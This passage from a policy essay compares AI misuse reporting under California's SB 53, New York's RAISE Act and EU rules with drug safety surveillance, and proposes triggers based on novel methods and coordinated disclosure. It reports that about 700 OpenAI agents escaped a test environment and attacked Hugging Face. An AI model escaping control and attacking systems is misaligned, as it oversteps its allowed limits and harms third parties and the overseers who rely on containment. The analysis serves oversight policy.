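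A drug company wouldn't have to file a 15-day report about six attempts either, because there is no patient. In Europe, though, it would have to keep looking for signals and describe them in its next benefit-risk report, so the regulator would eventually hear about a suspicion that never became a case. The state AI laws have no similar requirement for suspected misuse. New York's law requires summaries of some risk assessments, normally every three months, but only for catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its own models.

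Much worse misuse could also fall outside the state laws. If SB 53 had been in force during the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the company probably wouldn't have had to report it, because people made the main decisions and no known damage came near $1 billion. The European Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches might have applied, depending on how much harm the break-ins caused.

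New York's reporting deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but the difference hardly matters for emerging misuse, which would not trigger either deadline. US drug law gives priority to cases that are both serious and new. The AI laws consider only severity, and the two states set the threshold so high that a kind of misuse could spread for years before anyone had to report it.

### Enforcement so far

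The first big test of California's reporting law, SB 53, involved a loss of control rather than misuse. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the agents' behaviour had arisen during an evaluation. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators the company had given limited access.

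Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Outsiders will get some evidence soon, because the first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A summary with no incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies missed or hid incidents, or that the definition excludes almost everything.

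On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which are much older and broader than SB 53. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the suit accuses the company of deceptive claims about safety. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation of the competition law. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum penalty under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, but a company can't be penalized for failing to report if the reporting duty never applied to it.

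The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If so, OpenAI had records of more than 50 incidents that it did not make public.

New York's penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that these are a tenth of the amounts in the original act. The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

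### What a threat report can show

Where companies have no legal duty to report AI misuse, outsiders learn about it mostly from threat reports, in which companies describe operations they have stopped. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish them. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and biology. The company hopes other developers will recognise similar patterns on their own platforms.

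The closest equivalent in medicine is a case series, in which doctors describe patients they found interesting. A good case series can establish that a harm exists and show how it develops, but it can't show how common the harm is, because the doctors chose the patients and don't know how many others took the drug without trouble.

Suppose a provider stops 200 operations in a year, 190 of them fraud and ten espionage. It publishes the ten most notable, seven of which are espionage. Espionage makes up 5% of the operations stopped but 70% of those in the report. If the number of frauds doubles the next year, the report may still describe only three. Pooling several companies' reports wouldn't fix this, because a disproportionality test on them would mostly measure what each company chooses to publish.

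The missing denominator also makes low counts of misuse hard to interpret. The only misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, that Anthropic found among these cases was an operation that copied a model's outputs to train another. The safeguards on those models may work, fewer people may have used them, or the people misusing them may have been better at hiding it. The number of conversations with each model would help distinguish between the first two explanations, but would not help test the third.

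Even counting the published cases is hard, because companies use different names for the same activity. Anthropic calls one Russian espionage group GTG-20006 and links it to a group that others call Midnight Blizzard. The group took over the Wi-Fi systems of hotel suppliers to infect guests' devices, a method that Microsoft had described in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. A researcher who didn't know these names were connected could count one operation several times, much as the same patient can appear in both the US and the WHO drug databases.

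Companies could fix much of this without revealing more about individual cases. Each report could include a table of all confirmed operations in the period, not just the notable ones. The table would give the number of unconnected actors in each category, how the company found them, how much the models were used and which detectors changed. In drug safety, a periodic benefit-risk report gives much the same kind of information alongside its individual cases.

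### What companies tell each other

Some warnings go directly from one company to another. OpenAI found the Cambodian scam group through a tip from WhatsApp, and Anthropic warned other AI companies about the platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Gailmard and colleagues note that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended a centre for sharing information about AI security threats. Under these arrangements, each company decides what to share.

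Sharing would help most when each provider has too few cases to tell a real increase from chance. Suppose three providers each expect 0.5 actors a month to try a certain fraud, and in one month each sees two. Chance alone would give a provider two or more about once in 11 months, so none of them has much reason to investigate. Together they expected 1.5 actors and saw six, and chance would produce six or more only about once in 220 months.

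This assumes that the six actors are different people. If the same two people have accounts with all three providers, the evidence is much weaker. The providers could check by comparing scrambled versions of email addresses or card numbers, which would reveal matches without any provider handing over its full customer list. People who use a different card for each provider would still look like separate actors. Any matches would also supply the overlap needed for a capture–recapture estimate.

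Companies already use shared databases of known child abuse images. These work because copies of an image stay nearly the same, whereas a fraudster can keep rewording a prompt. Providers would therefore have to share a description of the fraud method and a few examples, and each would then train its own classifier on imitations of those examples.

A government body could collect such warnings and pass them on. Gailmard and colleagues describe a US pilot in which CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems, leading them to fix or limit more than 3 million vulnerabilities. The state AI laws authorise California and New York to forward incident reports to other parts of government, but set out no procedure for warning other developers or a bank whose customers are at risk. New York's office is part of the department that supervises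 the state's banks, so it would be well placed to recognise a new fraud, but nobody is required to report one.

### Public databases and the cases they never hear about

In principle, the six accounts could be reported to the AI Incident Database, which accepts "near harm" as well as harm. Anyone can submit a report, and the database runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions. But only the provider knows about the accounts, and it has no obligation to report them.

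The other large public collections have the same limitation. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the OECD's monitor searches reputable news media for incidents in which harm has occurred. The AIAAIC Repository includes events that could cause harm, but its definition requires them to be public already. These databases can help researchers study misuse once it is known, but they are usually too slow to warn of a new method.

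They also lack most of what makes drug databases statistically useful. A drug manufacturer has to report a serious, unexpected reaction whether or not it is newsworthy, so the FDA receives many dull reports along with the dramatic ones. Disproportionality analysis depends on the dull reports as its comparison group.

### Narrow or wide reporting

Gailmard and colleagues want governments to require reports of only a few severe and clearly defined events at first, such as critical safety failures and security breaches. Reports of less severe harms would be voluntary. They argue that vague or broad duties discourage companies from taking part and give the agency too many poor reports. The agency can widen the duty later, once it has the staff and experience. Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring safety in health records, started with narrow criteria, and California has amended its data breach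 law several times to cover new kinds of personal data.

Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also favour a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting. The disagreement is over how wide a range of events should be reported. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase's 2025 proposal for mandatory reporting counts near misses as incidents. Each report would follow a standard form covering the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected and the context. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses to find dangerous conditions, while AI has no widely used system for doing so.

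The case for reporting near misses is strong in aviation, where a near collision reveals the same weakness as a collision and regulators can learn about it without anyone dying. For AI misuse, however, almost everything a provider detects would count as a near miss. If every banned account required a report, Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 would amount to nearly 23 million reports a year, almost four times as many as the FDA receives for all its products.

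Neither design handles the six accounts well. The provider can choose whether to report them under a narrow duty, while under a very wide one it reports them along with millions of others, so the agency has to find them again.

Novelty would probably be a better trigger, as in the American drug rule. A provider would file one short report for each new method instead of one per account. It could file the report when, say, three unconnected actors use a method that fits none of its existing categories and would cause serious harm if it worked. The European early warning system for new drugs already works in a similar way, though it needs only one confirmed sample. If the six accounts belonged to at least three people, the fraud would be reportable within days of its discovery. New York might be able to introduce such a duty without another law, because the amended act lets the new office consider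 additional reporting requirements.

Providers can evade this trigger because they decide what is new. A company that wanted to avoid reports could call every method a variation on an old one, or stop looking for unfamiliar patterns. Any duty that depends on what a company knows gives it some reason to avoid finding out. Drug regulators limit this problem by inspecting companies and requiring them to search for signals. An AI regulator would need similar powers, such as checking a random sample of a provider's closed investigations.

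### Liability, confidentiality and readers with bad intentions

Companies also avoid reporting because a report can be used against them in court. Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 US reporting systems and found several that protect the people who report. Doctors who voluntarily report a drug reaction are protected against civil claims. Pilots who report a mistake to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, are immune from some penalties, including licence suspension. Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting AI companies from punishment if they report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent.

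It is hard to decide how far that protection should go. A pilot who reports misreading an altitude usually gained little from the mistake, but an AI company may have earned money from a product it knew was helping fraudsters. If filing a report protected the company from lawsuits, the regulator would get its information, but victims would lose the chance to sue for compensation. It seems fairer to stop courts from treating the report itself as an admission, as in US drug law, while letting victims use the underlying logs and emails as evidence.

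Confidentiality is easier to grant, and both states have exempted incident reports from public records requests. This encourages companies to be frank but makes it hard to tell whether anyone acts on the reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. All 11 systems in Gailmard and colleagues' comparison give the public some access to data, even if only to summaries or anonymised reports. Outside researchers in one American project, founded in 1998, used such access to identify reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that neither trials nor routine surveillance had detected.

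Governments also need staff to read the reports. The FDA's seven old databases cost about $37 million a year to run. The US AI Safety Institute, which has since been renamed, had a budget of $10 million for all its work in 2024. New York will fund its new office by charging large developers, which should protect the office from budget cuts. Europe's national authorities are less prepared. The trade news site Forkast reports that in June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that will oversee the AI Act. This shortage mainly affects reporting under Article 73, since the AI Office handles general-purpose models itself.

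Regulators would also need to know how much each model is used. Gailmard and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. Providers have these figures but treat many of them as commercial secrets. Providers could share the figures with regulators in confidence and publish only the resulting rates.

Real-time publication would be a mistake for emerging misuse, although it suits drug reports, where publishing a side effect doesn't make the drug cause it more often. Publishing a new fraud method can teach it to thousands of people, and may also show the original fraudsters how the provider found them.

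Software security uses a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer first and waits for a repair before publishing. For the six accounts, the provider could send the full method to the regulator, other providers and affected banks within days. Once classifiers could block the method, it could publish a general description that left out the exact prompts and the clue that gave the fraudsters away. The delay would need a fixed limit, perhaps 90 days, because some methods have no complete fix and a company could otherwise keep an embarrassing case secret indefinitely. If the fraud was already spreading, the public warning should come sooner, since a tenant who has heard of the trick can phone the landlord before paying.
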